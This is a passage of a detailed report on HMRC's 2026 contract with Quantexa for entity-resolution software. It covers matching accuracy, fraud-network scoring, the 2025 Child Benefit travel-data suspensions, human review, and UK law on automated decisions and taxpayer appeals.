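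At HMRC, a call handler could then see a cautious version of Katherine Doyle's record, drawn from her tax registrations, while a fraud investigator could see a wider one that includes possible matches and restricted intelligence. Both would use the same database, but the call handler would not see the sensitive material. This fits poorly with HMRC's stated aim of a "single version of the truth", since two officials could look up the same taxpayer and find different records. HMRC does not appear to have said whether it uses the feature. The 2024 specification described one large load of records followed by daily updates, which a conventional system could also handle.

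Technical guides describe these functions, which is some evidence for them, but Quantexa's performance figures are marketing. The same guide advertises 99% accuracy and resolution 60 times faster without describing the test behind either number, and Quantexa's *Frequently asked questions* repeats the 99%. "Accuracy" could mean several things here. If it means the share of pairs classified correctly, a program that never joined any records would score more than 99.99%, because nearly all of the 800 trillion pairs are not matches. If it means that 1% of records end up in the wrong entity, that would be 400,000 records out of 40 million. A useful claim would give the share of accepted matches that are correct and the share of true matches that the software finds, on data like HMRC's.

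Quantexa also calls its software transparent and "white-box", meaning that customers can inspect its logic. Customers may well be able to, but outsiders can see less, because Quantexa's *Entity Resolution Collection* lists most of the detailed articles, including one on what makes a good compound, as requiring a login.

### Splink and recent tests

The government already has matching software that anyone can inspect. The Ministry of Justice developed Splink for its own records and published it because colleagues across government had the same problem, according to Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023). Splink can match companies as well as people. According to its *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, it can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute and more than 100 million on larger systems.

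Germany's federal statistics office uses Splink too. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulates a census built from government registers and uses Splink in 1,458 test scenarios. The study cites four earlier comparisons to support its claim that the Fellegi-Sunter model still generally performs best. It first joins records that agree exactly on the main fields, then applies Splink to the rest.

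Language models have not changed this for ordinary records of people. Dasanaike built a matching program called EnsembleLink from small, freely available language models and tested it against Splink and two other programs. One test searched a million voter records for North Carolina voters who had changed address, using only name and year of birth. EnsembleLink did as well as Splink on clean administrative records. It also matched some records that Splink missed, and it could match names in different scripts, such as Arabic and English, which can't be matched by comparing letters.

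That could help HMRC with foreign companies and badly completed forms. Cost and confidentiality limit the choice of model. One rival program sent records to a commercial language model, and running it on all the tests cost about $245. HMRC could run EnsembleLink on its own computers, so it would not have to send taxpayers' details elsewhere. EnsembleLink took about ten minutes to match 1,000 people against a million records on one graphics processor. HMRC has 40,000 times as many people to match, so it would probably use a conventional method first and use language models only for the difficult cases.

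No published test appears to compare Quantexa with Splink or EnsembleLink on the same records, so it is impossible to say whether HMRC gets better matches than free software would have given it. Splink leaves more for the customer to build. It links records and draws charts of the results, but it does not come with screens for investigators, controls on who may see which source, or a company under contract to fix faults. HMRC may consider those worth paying for even if the matching is no better.

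### A small fraud network

Matching is also the groundwork for finding fraud. Four invented companies register for VAT within six weeks of each other and soon claim repayments:

| Company | Director | Address | Repayment account | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Catering | Daniel Reeve | 14 Quay Street | ending 771 | £8,900 |
| Birch Cleaning | Danny Reeve | 9 Mill Lane | ending 204 | £9,400 |
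| Cedar Interiors | Sara Holt | 14 Quay St | ending 204 | £9,100 |
| Dogwood Haulage | Sara Holt | 60 Station Road | ending 358 | £8,700 |

None of the claims looks unusual by itself. Entity resolution first establishes that Daniel and Danny Reeve, who have the same date of birth, are probably the same man, and that the two spellings of Quay Street are one address. The software can then link the four small claims, which total £36,100, into one network. Reeve connects Alder to Birch, the bank account connects Birch to Cedar, and the address connects Cedar back to Alder. Sara Holt connects Dogwood to the network.

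The network depends on correct matches. Only Sara Holt's name links Dogwood to the other companies, so if there are two Sara Holts, a false match has linked an innocent haulage company to a suspected fraud. The risk is greater when the evidence comes from the public register of companies, which shows only the month and year of a director's birth. Agreement on month and year is about 30 times weaker as evidence than agreement on the full date. Conversely, if the software matched neither the Reeves nor the two spellings of the address, Alder would drop out of the network.

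Some links are also too common to mean anything. If 5,000 companies use the address of the same company formation agent, that address connects 12.5 million pairs. Engineers have to remove such links or give them less weight. Maisey describes how Quantexa's software uses rules to group and trim the full network into simpler views. A simpler view may show a link between Alder and Cedar without showing that dozens of other businesses share the building. An investigator can check this in the full view, which keeps the links to the original records.

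Suppose HMRC applies a rule that flags any bank account receiving VAT repayments for more than one company. The rule catches Birch and Cedar but misses Alder and Dogwood. It also catches groups of companies that legitimately share an account. The rule's advantage is that anybody can understand why it flagged a company, but this also makes it easy for criminals to work out that they can avoid it by opening another account.

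A trained model combines several signs and learns from past cases how much weight to give each. Suppose 0.5% of networks of this size are fraudulent, and the model multiplies the odds of fraud by 7 for a shared repayment account, by 5 for registrations within two months and by 4 for having no employees. All three signs apply here, which gives a risk score of 41%. The model flags all four companies together, and would still flag them if they used separate accounts but showed enough other signs.

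An honest family that starts several small businesses at once may show the same signs as a fraud network, and the model can allow for that only if its past cases include enough such families. Those cases come from investigations HMRC chose to open, so a type of fraud nobody looked for will be missing from them or labelled honest. In the system Voets describes, scores for documents and transactions feed into scores for people and companies, which feed into a score for the network. A false match at the document or transaction level can therefore raise every score that depends on it.

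The software would draw the same network and give it the same score whether the links were innocent or signs of fraud, but an investigator can find out which they are. She might learn that 14 Quay Street is a serviced office with 60 tenants, that Reeve and Holt are married, and that the shared account belongs to the bookkeeper who handles their VAT. Or she might ask for invoices and receive four sets with the same layout and consecutive numbers.

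### Tracing a result back to its cause

HMRC could explain some steps more fully than others afterwards. The score for a pair of records is the easiest to explain. Splink displays it as a chart showing how much each field adds to or subtracts from the total. In the manual's example, Splink starts at −6.67, adds 4.74 for the forename, 6.49 for the surname and 8.00 for the email address, then subtracts 1.97 for the date of birth and 1.12 for the city. The total of about 9.48 means a 99.9% chance of a match. An official could use such a chart to show a taxpayer why the software joined two records, and the taxpayer could point out any mistakes.

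Quantexa produces tables of the records that led the software to form each entity, which should serve a similar purpose. For a large entity, the official would have to follow the links from record to record to find the weak one. Missed matches are much harder to trace. If blocking kept two records apart, the software never compared them, so there is no score to examine.

How easily a risk score can be explained depends on the type of model. The three multipliers in the example are easy to see, but Quantexa also advertises machine learning that analyses the shape of a whole network, and such a model may combine hundreds of features. Engineers can only estimate which features mattered most to a particular score. That estimate helps explain the score, but it doesn't show that the company being scored did anything wrong.

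The software rebuilds some entities on request. By the time a taxpayer challenges a decision, the data, compounds and thresholds may have changed, so looking up the same person may give a different result. To show what an investigator originally saw, HMRC would need to have saved the entity or the data and settings that produced it. For its health data product, Quantexa promises to keep logs of user activity for at least 12 months. Tax disputes often last more than a year, so HMRC would need to keep its own records for longer.

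## The May 2026 award: terms, scope and price

Quantexa announced the award on 14 May 2026 as a "10-year partnership" to modernise HMRC's data and prepare it for AI. The award notice, titled *Entity Resolution Service*, does not mention AI or fraud. According to the copy held by Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, HMRC was buying "Enterprise-unrestricted Entity Resolution software" and professional services "to support run and in-life change".

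The notice does not define "enterprise-unrestricted". It most likely means HMRC may use the software anywhere in the department, with no limit on the number of users, records or tax systems. Unlike the 2024 contract, the new one includes help with running the software and changing it over its life, for example when HMRC adds another tax to the matching or adjusts the compounds.

The contract runs for eight years, and HMRC can extend it by up to 24 months. Bloomberg Tax reported that HMRC gave the end date as March 2034, so the contract will last ten years only if HMRC uses the full extension. An eight-year term ending then would have started around the end of March 2026, about six weeks before the announcement. The 2024 contract ran until 18 September 2026, so the two probably overlapped for over five months, which would have given HMRC time to move the work to the new contract.

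### How HMRC chose Quantexa

The contract is a call-off under Vertical Application Solutions (RM6259), a framework for sector-specific software that Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency, set up in 2023. Crown Commercial Service's *Vertical Application Solutions* (2023) lists 34 successful suppliers for Lot 5, the part HMRC used. Lot 5, "Blue Light Solutions", mainly serves the emergency services, with products such as command and control systems and digital forensics. It also covers fraud detection and data analytics, which is presumably why HMRC could use it for tax records. But the choice of lot is not evidence that HMRC bought fraud detection, because the lot covers many kinds of product and the notice names only one.

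A buyer using the framework can either award a contract directly from a catalogue or hold a further competition among the suppliers in the lot, according to *Vertical Application Solutions*, a guide from the Government Commercial Agency (called the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026). Stotles' copy of the notice does not show which route HMRC took or how many firms bid, although the official original may contain more. It is therefore unclear whether any rival quoted a price for this job. The suppliers competed for their places on the framework in 2023, when quality counted for 82% of the marks and price for 18%, but that competition could not have tested what each would charge to match HMRC's records three years later.

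Quantexa would have had an advantage in any competition. HMRC had been using its software for about 18 months, and the 2024 contract required HMRC engineers to train on it. A rival would have had to rebuild the matching rules and retrain the staff, and HMRC would have paid for both.

The contract's length also matters for competition. The framework can last four years at most, but it sets no maximum length for contracts placed under it. HMRC could therefore sign an eight-year contract near the end of the framework's life, which will run for about seven years after the framework closes.

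Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was quoted by Global Government Forum presenting the deal as progress on a complaint he had heard from AI founders, that British startups still find it too hard to sell to government. But the award is better evidence that an established supplier can expand within government than that a new one can get in. By 2026 Quantexa had already won work from the Cabinet Office, the Public Sector Fraud Authority and HMRC itself, and it had more than 800 employees. The Contracts Finder notice for the 2024 contract lists it as a small or medium-sized enterprise, although that category is normally limited to 250 employees.

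### What £175 million covers

The notice gives a single value of £175,000,000, without dividing it between the first eight years and the extensions or between licences and services. Global Government Forum described the contract as "potentially" worth that much over ten years, and Quantexa also gave the sum as a ten-year figure. It is therefore probably an upper limit that includes the extensions, which public bodies usually count when they value a contract. HMRC does not appear to have published how much it has committed to pay.

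If the £175 million covers ten years, the average is £17.5 million a year, and HMRC would pay about £140 million if it ended the contract in March 2034. If the £175 million covers only the first eight years, the average is £21.9 million a year, and any extension would add to the total.

The notice does not state whether the £175 million includes VAT. The figure probably excludes it, because values under older frameworks normally do, as does the Crown Commercial Service's £1.84 billion estimate of total purchases under this one. Adding VAT at 20% would bring the price to £210 million. This would affect HMRC's budget but make little difference to the public finances, because Quantexa would pay the VAT back to HMRC.

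| | 2024 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Value | £1,998,161 | £175 million |
| Term | Two years | Eight years, plus up to two more |
| Average cost per year | £1.0 million | £17.5 million over ten years, or £21.9 million over eight |
| Scope | Four tax systems | Unrestricted use across HMRC |
| Support for the live system | Only if both sides added it | Included |

HMRC will pay Quantexa roughly 18 to 22 times as much each year as before. The wider scope explains part of the increase, but perhaps less than it seems to. HMRC's unique records now span 54 taxes, benefits and duties, but the four systems in the first contract already held records on most of the country's taxpayers, so the rest would add far fewer new people than the jump from four to 54 suggests. Many more users, permanent support and a larger team of Quantexa engineers could account for much of the difference. Quantexa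 may also have priced the first contract low to help win a larger one. Without a breakdown of the price, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

The contract works out at £17.5 million a year, or about 38p for each of HMRC's 45.7 million individual and business customers. Connect cost about £9 million a year while HMRC was building it, so the new contract is about twice as expensive before allowing for inflation. Quantexa's revenue was £126 million in the year to March 2025, according to The Next Web, and £17.5 million would equal about 14% of that. Quantexa would not want to lose such a large customer, which should help HMRC negotiate an extension, but HMRC will find it harder to leave as it builds more of its work on the software.

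According to its figures for March 2024, HMRC expected the whole Unique Customer Record programme to bring in £175 million, coincidentally the same amount as the price of the new contract. If joined records produced only that much, they would just cover that price. HMRC presumably expects much more from wider use of the software, but it does not appear to have published the business case.

### The promised uses

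HMRC's statements about the contract are fairly modest. Its spokesperson mentioned only linking records, reducing duplication and getting things right first time "while continuing to tackle fraud and non-compliance". In its announcement, Quantexa (2026) went a little further, promising to help identify "tax at risk" and describing the programme as groundwork for advanced AI.

The more specific promises come from interviews and press reports. Vishal Marria, Quantexa's chief executive, told City AM that the goal was to aim investigations at professional criminal networks instead of honest taxpayers who had made administrative errors. Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help identify fraud*, which draws on a BBC interview with Marria, adds two uses, fixing unintentional errors and tracing payments made under the wrong reference number. ITPro's *This is a practical step that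 paves the way* is more cautious about errors, and says wider automated detection "could" follow once HMRC adopts more AI.

| Promised use | Who stated it, and how firmly | What it relies on | Support in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined records | HMRC and Quantexa, as the main purpose | Matching | Direct |
| Finding fraud networks | Quantexa, as a goal; HMRC mentions fraud only in general terms | Matching and network analysis, often with a trained risk model | For the matching |
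| Correcting errors in returns | Engadget, as planned; ITPro, as a later possibility | Matching, then simple rules or a trained risk model | For the matching |
| Better customer service | HMRC, Quantexa and the AI minister, as an expected benefit | Matching for a complete record; generative AI for summaries and answers | For the matching |
| Tracing payments with wrong or missing references | Engadget and City AM, as planned | Matching | Indirect, since it does not mention payments |
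| A base for later AI | Quantexa, as "groundwork"; the AI minister, as help to deploy AI at scale | Matching first, then whatever models HMRC adds | For the matching |

The software is well suited to tracing payments. Suppose Katherine Doyle owes £3,240.18 under Self Assessment and mistypes one digit of her taxpayer reference when she pays. HMRC has the money but cannot match it to her bill, so it sends her a reminder and starts to charge interest. Matching software could compare the payer's name, bank account and amount with outstanding bills. The exact sum of £3,240.18 would be strong evidence of a match, whereas a round £500 would be weak evidence, because many people pay in instalments of that size. The task is harder if the mistyped reference belongs to somebody else, because the payment then goes to that person's account and does not appear to be lost. The software has to recognise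 that it does not belong there.

The notice gives less support to the claim that the contract covers fraud detection. HMRC paid for network generation in 2024, so the new contract may well include it. But the notice contains no indication of a trained risk model to rank those networks, or of screens on which investigators could search them. Its three-sentence description may omit these features, but the claim that £175 million is the price of an AI fraud detector rests more on press coverage than on the notice.

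The claim that the contract includes generative AI has the weakest support. The Next Web reported that Quantexa's work would include software to summarise case documents and answer caseworkers' questions, but neither the notice nor Quantexa's announcement mentions it. City AM reported, without naming a source, that the platform would filter tips from a planned whistleblower scheme. The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that the contract was meant to clean up HMRC's data before it moves its systems out of old data centres by 2028. The timing fits, and removing duplicates before a move makes sense, but HMRC has not given this as a reason for the award.

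Some of these functions might come from a much larger contract that HMRC awarded five months later. On 15 October it chose Salesforce, whose software already holds the Central Customer Registry, to manage its dealings with taxpayers under a 15-year agreement worth up to £2 billion. *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Salesforce's AI agents would sort incoming queries and handle routine administration. Quantexa will work on the same system. Salesforce said that Quantexa's tools would give caseworkers real-time risk scores and help them uncover fraud networks.

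HMRC now plans to show its staff risk scores, although the announcement came from the supplier and does not explain what the scores will measure. It also does not specify which contract covers Quantexa's part. HMRC may be reusing the software it licensed in the spring, which the licence should allow because it permits unrestricted use. Or Salesforce may be paying Quantexa as a subcontractor, in which case HMRC's total spending on Quantexa could exceed £175 million.

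### The rise in complaints

The promised improvement in service is meant to address a real problem. Complaints about HMRC rose by about a third, from about 70,000 in 2020-21 to more than 93,000 in 2024-25. Greenberg, writing for the technology news site Digit, reported that the later figure came from a freedom of information request. Slow responses were among the most common complaints, according to Horton.

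Joined records could prevent some calls, such as the repeat calls people make when only one part of HMRC has recorded a new address. Call handlers should also answer questions faster if they can see all of a taxpayer's records on one screen.

The complaint figures do not show how many people complained about problems of this kind. A taxpayer may wait months for a reply because too few staff are answering letters, which matching software would not directly change. The starting year may also exaggerate the rise, since 2020-21 was the first full year of the pandemic and people may have complained less than usual. A better test would be whether HMRC receives fewer repeat calls and complaints about wrong names, wrong addresses and misplaced payments once the software covers more taxes. HMRC has not set a public target for any of these.

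### The separate search for deliberate evasion

While expanding its use of matching software, HMRC also opened a competition in July 2025 for tools to identify small businesses that deliberately evade tax. HMRC (2025) said in the tender notice that it already used large-scale analytics to find anomalies but had difficulty recognising evasive behaviour. The UK has about 5.45 million small businesses, and if HMRC cannot tell evasion from error, it spends money investigating the wrong people and burdens honest ones.

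HMRC invited bidders to suggest ways of predicting behaviour and new uses of data, either its own or other organisations'. It planned the competition in four stages:

1. Bidders submitted a video of up to five minutes and a transcript of up to 750 words. The proposed method counted for 75% of the marks and the bidder's skills for 25%.
2. Up to 12 bidders would spend about five weeks developing their ideas and then demonstrate them.
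3. Up to three would build and test prototypes in a 12-month pilot.
4. Those in the pilot would submit final bids for a contract worth an estimated £5 million before VAT, lasting one year with three possible one-year extensions.

HMRC received 11 tenders, seven of them from small or medium-sized firms, and announced two winners for the pilot stage in November 2025. They were BAE Systems Applied Intelligence, which had helped build Connect, and Coefficient Systems, a small London company. The signed contracts are worth £279,929 for BAE and £280,000 for Coefficient, both before VAT. HMRC set no performance targets in them because it wanted the suppliers to be free to change their aims as they learned.

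The pilots started on 6 February 2026, two months later than planned, and will end on 5 February 2027. HMRC had expected to choose a final supplier by 11 February 2027, six days after the pilots end. It will have to take final bids while the pilots are still running or delay its choice. HMRC does not appear to have published any results yet.

The competition is good evidence that HMRC did not expect record matching alone to solve evasion. HMRC signed the pilot contracts within about two months of the likely start of the Quantexa contract. The two purchases could still work together, since a model for telling dishonesty from carelessness first needs each business's returns linked across taxes.

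HMRC also disclosed far more about the smaller purchase, the evasion competition, publishing its procedure, marking scheme, number of bids and values with and without VAT. Stotles' copy of the Quantexa notice contains none of these details, although the contract is worth 35 times as much as the final evasion contract. The law probably explains part of the difference, because the evasion competition falls under the Procurement Act 2023 and its newer forms of notice, while Quantexa's framework dates from before the Act took effect.

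## Wrong flags, human review and the rights of taxpayers

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from HMRC. Suppose HMRC runs detection software over 12 million tax returns, of which 1%, or 120,000, are fraudulent. The software catches 80% of the fraudulent returns and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That produces 96,000 correct flags and 237,600 wrong ones, so only about 29% of the flags are correct. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because there are 99 honest returns for every fraudulent one.

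HMRC could not follow up all 333,600 of these flags either, since it carried out only 306,000 compliance checks across all taxes in 2025-26.

| Illustrative case | Fraud caught | Honest returns flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 2% | 96,000 | 237,600 | 29% |
| More fraud caught | 90% | 2% | 108,000 | 237,600 | 31% |
| Fewer wrong flags | 80% | 1% | 96,000 | 118,800 | 45% |
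| Both improvements | 90% | 1% | 108,000 | 118,800 | 48% |

Better matching can expose more fraud by finding missed matches and reduce wrong flags by removing false ones. Removing false matches raises the share of correct flags far more than finding missed matches does. But matching alone would halve the wrong flags only if half of them came from false matches, which may be optimistic because many discrepancies between correctly joined records have innocent explanations. For instance, Katherine Doyle's VAT returns may cover a different 12 months from her Self Assessment return.

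Starting with a riskier group also helps. If HMRC ran the original software on 1 million returns of which 5% were fraudulent, it would get 40,000 correct flags and 19,000 wrong ones, so 68% of the flags would be correct.

A taxpayer can find it hard to disprove a false match. Suppose HMRC joins Katherine's Self Assessment record to the VAT record of another Katherine Doyle, who runs a café with £60,000 more in sales than Katherine's bakery. An officer writes to ask why she left out £60,000 of sales. Katherine can produce every invoice she has and still not explain the gap, because the missing sales are not hers. If the officer trusts the link, she may seem to be hiding income. The officer cannot simply send her the café's records, because the law makes them confidential.

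Even if the officer accepts her figures, the same discrepancy will probably reappear next year unless somebody also removes the incorrect link between the records. HMRC may also fail to compare the café owner's own Self Assessment return with her VAT returns.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

HMRC acted on thousands of wrong flags in 2025, when it used travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC had mostly relied on parents to report a move, and it may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

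HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses. The Home Office compared these with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed some of them after checking its own records. It then suspended payments to the rest and asked them in writing for proof that they lived in the UK. It ended the claims of those who did not reply within a month.

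Both departments knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived. Airlines submit the details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The UK does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the data it collects when they enter.

HMRC tested the check in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first looked in payroll records for evidence that flagged claimants still worked in the UK, which cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found that 61% were not entitled to the money. It estimated that the pilot prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Home Office forecast savings of about £350 million over three to five years if the check became routine.

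Three things changed before the first full rollout in August 2025:

- HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions, without testing it first. The pilot's form had 14 questions.
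- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had started.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week at first and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the end of that month it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. A family with two children would lose about £45 a week at 2026-27 rates.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
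|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not entitled | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Entitled, after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments to 14,156 people whom it later confirmed as entitled or cleared through payroll records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, which summarises the investigation, gives a figure of over 8,000. That figure seems to exclude the people cleared through payroll records, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

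The missing payroll check explains only part of the problem. If HMRC had cleared those 5,327 people first, it would have suspended 18,467 claimants, and about 49% of them would have been ineligible, still well below the 61% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. But the five-year search also flagged parents whose children had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

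Gaps in the travel data caused more wrong flags. The Home Office searched only flights, so a parent who flew out and came back by ferry or train could seem never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland were particularly affected because they could fly home through Dublin and cross the land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* reported on a mother whose record showed a flight she had never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis.

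According to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow, but HMRC told him that it had no record of his return. The Home Office may have linked his outward flight to him but not his return, perhaps because of a difference in his name, so that he appeared to have stayed in Austria.

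### How HMRC corrected the check

HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October as calls from claimants increased and MPs and journalists raised cases. At the end of the month it stopped opening enquiries, apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check and used the results to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It had completed 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by the end of December, but it could not tell the auditors how long, on average, people had waited for their money.

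Early in these corrections, HMRC had restored payments to 1,979 families and maintained that most of the roughly 23,500 suspensions were legitimate, according to SC Media UK's *Data breach claims hit HMRC after benefit suspensions*. The final figures contradict that, because even if every undecided claimant turned out to be ineligible, the ineligible share would be only about 41%.

HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was responsible for the check. Staff had agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check and lengthen the form, without a formal risk assessment. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the results, and HMRC did not tell the board about the changes.

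The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended payments to more eligible people than necessary and damaged public trust. It also found that the rollout had produced estimated gross savings of £60 million, and it urged HMRC to keep trying new methods. HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls by February 2026 and paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April. The low compensation total is weak evidence that the harm was small, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be paid.

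HMRC restarted the check in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now looks at payroll records first, uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data as well as flight data, and gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. A separate team checked every case at first.

### What the case means for Quantexa's software

The Home Office did the matching, and there is no sign that Quantexa's software was involved, so the case does not show how accurately that software joins records or scores risks. Most of the known causes were also not errors in entity resolution, since a record could be matched to the right mother and still be wrong about whether she boarded the aircraft.

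Joined records might even have prevented some of the harm. HMRC already held evidence that thousands of these people worked in the UK, but its temporary staff could not interpret it. Putting each claimant's payroll, Self Assessment and benefit records in one place might have made the check simpler. The check could also have covered sole traders such as Katherine Doyle, whose earnings do not appear in payroll records. HMRC is now considering Self Assessment data as another way to check where claimants live.

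The case is much better evidence of how HMRC can behave when it receives a large number of plausible matches. HMRC lacked the staff to operate a safeguard that had worked in the pilot, so it removed the safeguard. The same could happen with Quantexa's software, however good its matching, if it produces flags faster than trained officers can examine them.

### Promises of human review

Engadget reported that Quantexa had told the BBC that people would check its software's findings and that the technology would "support human decision-making, not replace it". *HMRC's AI ambitions*, a summary of the plans by the accountancy firm Crowe, also reports that staff will have to check automated decisions about taxpayers manually. HMRC has made similar promises about its other tools, saying in 2025 that AI used in criminal investigations would not replace human decisions, according to the BBC's *HMRC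 using AI to scour suspected tax cheats' social media*. In the same report, Chris Etherington, a partner at the accountancy firm RSM UK, warned that automation carried risks.

The most specific promise of human oversight concerns the Salesforce system that will show caseworkers Quantexa's risk scores. In its October announcement, Salesforce (2026) said that trained HMRC staff would oversee "every taxpayer decision". Quantexa's announcement in May had a different emphasis, presenting the software as a base for "augmented and automated decision-making".

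These statements can all be true if HMRC automates minor steps and leaves the final decision to an official. But some of those steps strongly influence the decision. HMRC cannot check millions of matches by hand, so an officer will usually see records that software has already joined. If the officer reviews only the discrepancy, nobody has checked the link between the records, which may be wrong.

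The Child Benefit case shows that human involvement can do little to prevent wrong decisions. HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated the suspensions, because staff followed guidance and considered each claimant's circumstances. Yet staff started by suspending payments to people whom HMRC's own payroll records could have cleared. They had not been trained to use those records or told to check them first. For a review to work, the officer has to see the evidence and be free to reject the flag, preferably before any payments stop.

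In the illustrative example, an officer who accepted every flag would be wrong about seven times in ten. HMRC could test whether its officers do better by recording how often they reject a flag and sending them some cases without the score for comparison. Officers in the test would need to examine the evidence themselves. But according to Crowe, HMRC has given Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 28,000 staff, and compliance officers will be able to use it to analyse taxpayers' data and documents. They might then rely on Copilot to check another AI system's flags.

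### The law on automated decisions

The law gives taxpayers less protection than these promises would. Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK's data protection rules generally prohibited decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if no human took part, with narrow exceptions such as decisions authorised by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new system as more permissive and reliant on safeguards. The change is not retroactive, so the old rules covered the Child Benefit suspensions of 2025.

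Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if no person has "meaningful" involvement. HMRC can take such a decision if it tells the person about it and lets them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Suspending a family's benefit would almost certainly count as a significant decision. Choosing a return for a routine check might not, since a check does not by itself change how much tax anyone owes.

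A stricter rule remains for sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. The law firm Littler explains that the restriction now applies only when a significant decision relies entirely or partly on such data, although some safeguards apply to other decisions too. Most tax records contain little sensitive data, but HMRC asked Child Benefit claimants for summaries of their medical records. The stricter rule would now apply if software alone decided claims using those summaries.

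The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. The definition of meaningful involvement matters a great deal for HMRC, because if an officer approves hundreds of suspensions a day from a list, it is doubtful that anyone has meaningfully taken part in each decision. SC Media UK reported that the ICO contacted HMRC after the Child Benefit suspensions to assess whether the data sharing met the legal standards of accuracy, necessity and proportionality.

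Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows HMRC to do anything that tax legislation allows one of its officers to do, with or without a computer. Parliament passed it after taxpayers argued that notices and penalties were invalid because no identifiable officer had issued them, and applied it to past decisions as well. The section covers who or what can exercise a power, so HMRC must still meet the legal conditions for using that power and follow data protection rules.

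Under these laws, human review before every tax decision is mostly a matter of HMRC policy. HMRC could automate many decisions and offer a human review only to people who complained afterwards. An honest taxpayer would then have to notice any mistake and challenge it.

Companies have even less protection, because data protection law covers individuals. Katherine Doyle has these rights as a sole trader. If she turned the bakery into Harbour Bakes Ltd, the company would not have them, but she would keep them for information about herself.

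### Explanations and appeals

Marria, Quantexa's chief executive, told City AM that the software would be explainable enough for use in legal proceedings and that everything it did was "fully auditable". An official may well be able to trace how the software joined two records, but the taxpayer might not be able to see the explanation.

People can normally ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for government systems that classify people by risk to collect tax or detect false claims on public money. HMRC can withhold a person's classification if disclosing it would stop the system from working effectively. This is reasonable because a fraudster who knew his score could keep changing his returns until it fell. The exception is less convincing when HMRC has joined the wrong records, because an innocent person may need to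 know which ones to correct the mistake.

The contract may also limit what HMRC publishes. In its 2024 agreement with Quantexa, HMRC accepted that the software and its documentation were commercially sensitive. This gives HMRC a reason to resist disclosure, though it does not automatically exempt the material from freedom of information law. The same agreement required Quantexa to send HMRC quarterly reports on its performance, including any failures and what it was doing about them. Those reports could contain some of the information about accuracy that is missing from HMRC's public statements.

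A taxpayer cannot appeal against a risk score. If they file their Self Assessment return on time, HMRC can open an enquiry within 12 months of receiving it and does not have to give a reason. The taxpayer can ask a tribunal to order HMRC to finish the enquiry. If HMRC changes their tax bill, they normally have 30 days to appeal, and they can ask for another HMRC officer to review the decision before the case goes to the tribunal.

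The tribunal looks at the evidence about her tax, not at whether there was good reason for the software to flag her. She would generally have to show that the bill was too high, while HMRC would have to prove she was careless or dishonest to charge a penalty on that basis. In the café example, she should win once somebody recognises that the sales belong to another business. An appeal is therefore a safeguard against a wrong bill, but it does little about the time and cost of an enquiry that should never have started.

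Child Benefit claimants have to ask HMRC to reconsider its decision before they can appeal. By April 2026 HMRC had reopened 507, or about 5%, of the cases from the first rollout in which it had initially found the claimant ineligible. Families had already gone without payments by then, and an appeal could not get them the money when they needed it.

Since 19 June 2026, people have also had the right to complain directly to an organisation about how it uses their data. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists this among the changes made by the 2025 Act. The organisation must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. This could suit someone who has been falsely matched better than a tax appeal, because they can complain about the link itself without waiting for a tax bill. HMRC can still refuse to correct or disclose some data if that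 would be likely to prejudice the collection of tax.

### Transparency and the 2025 tribunal decision

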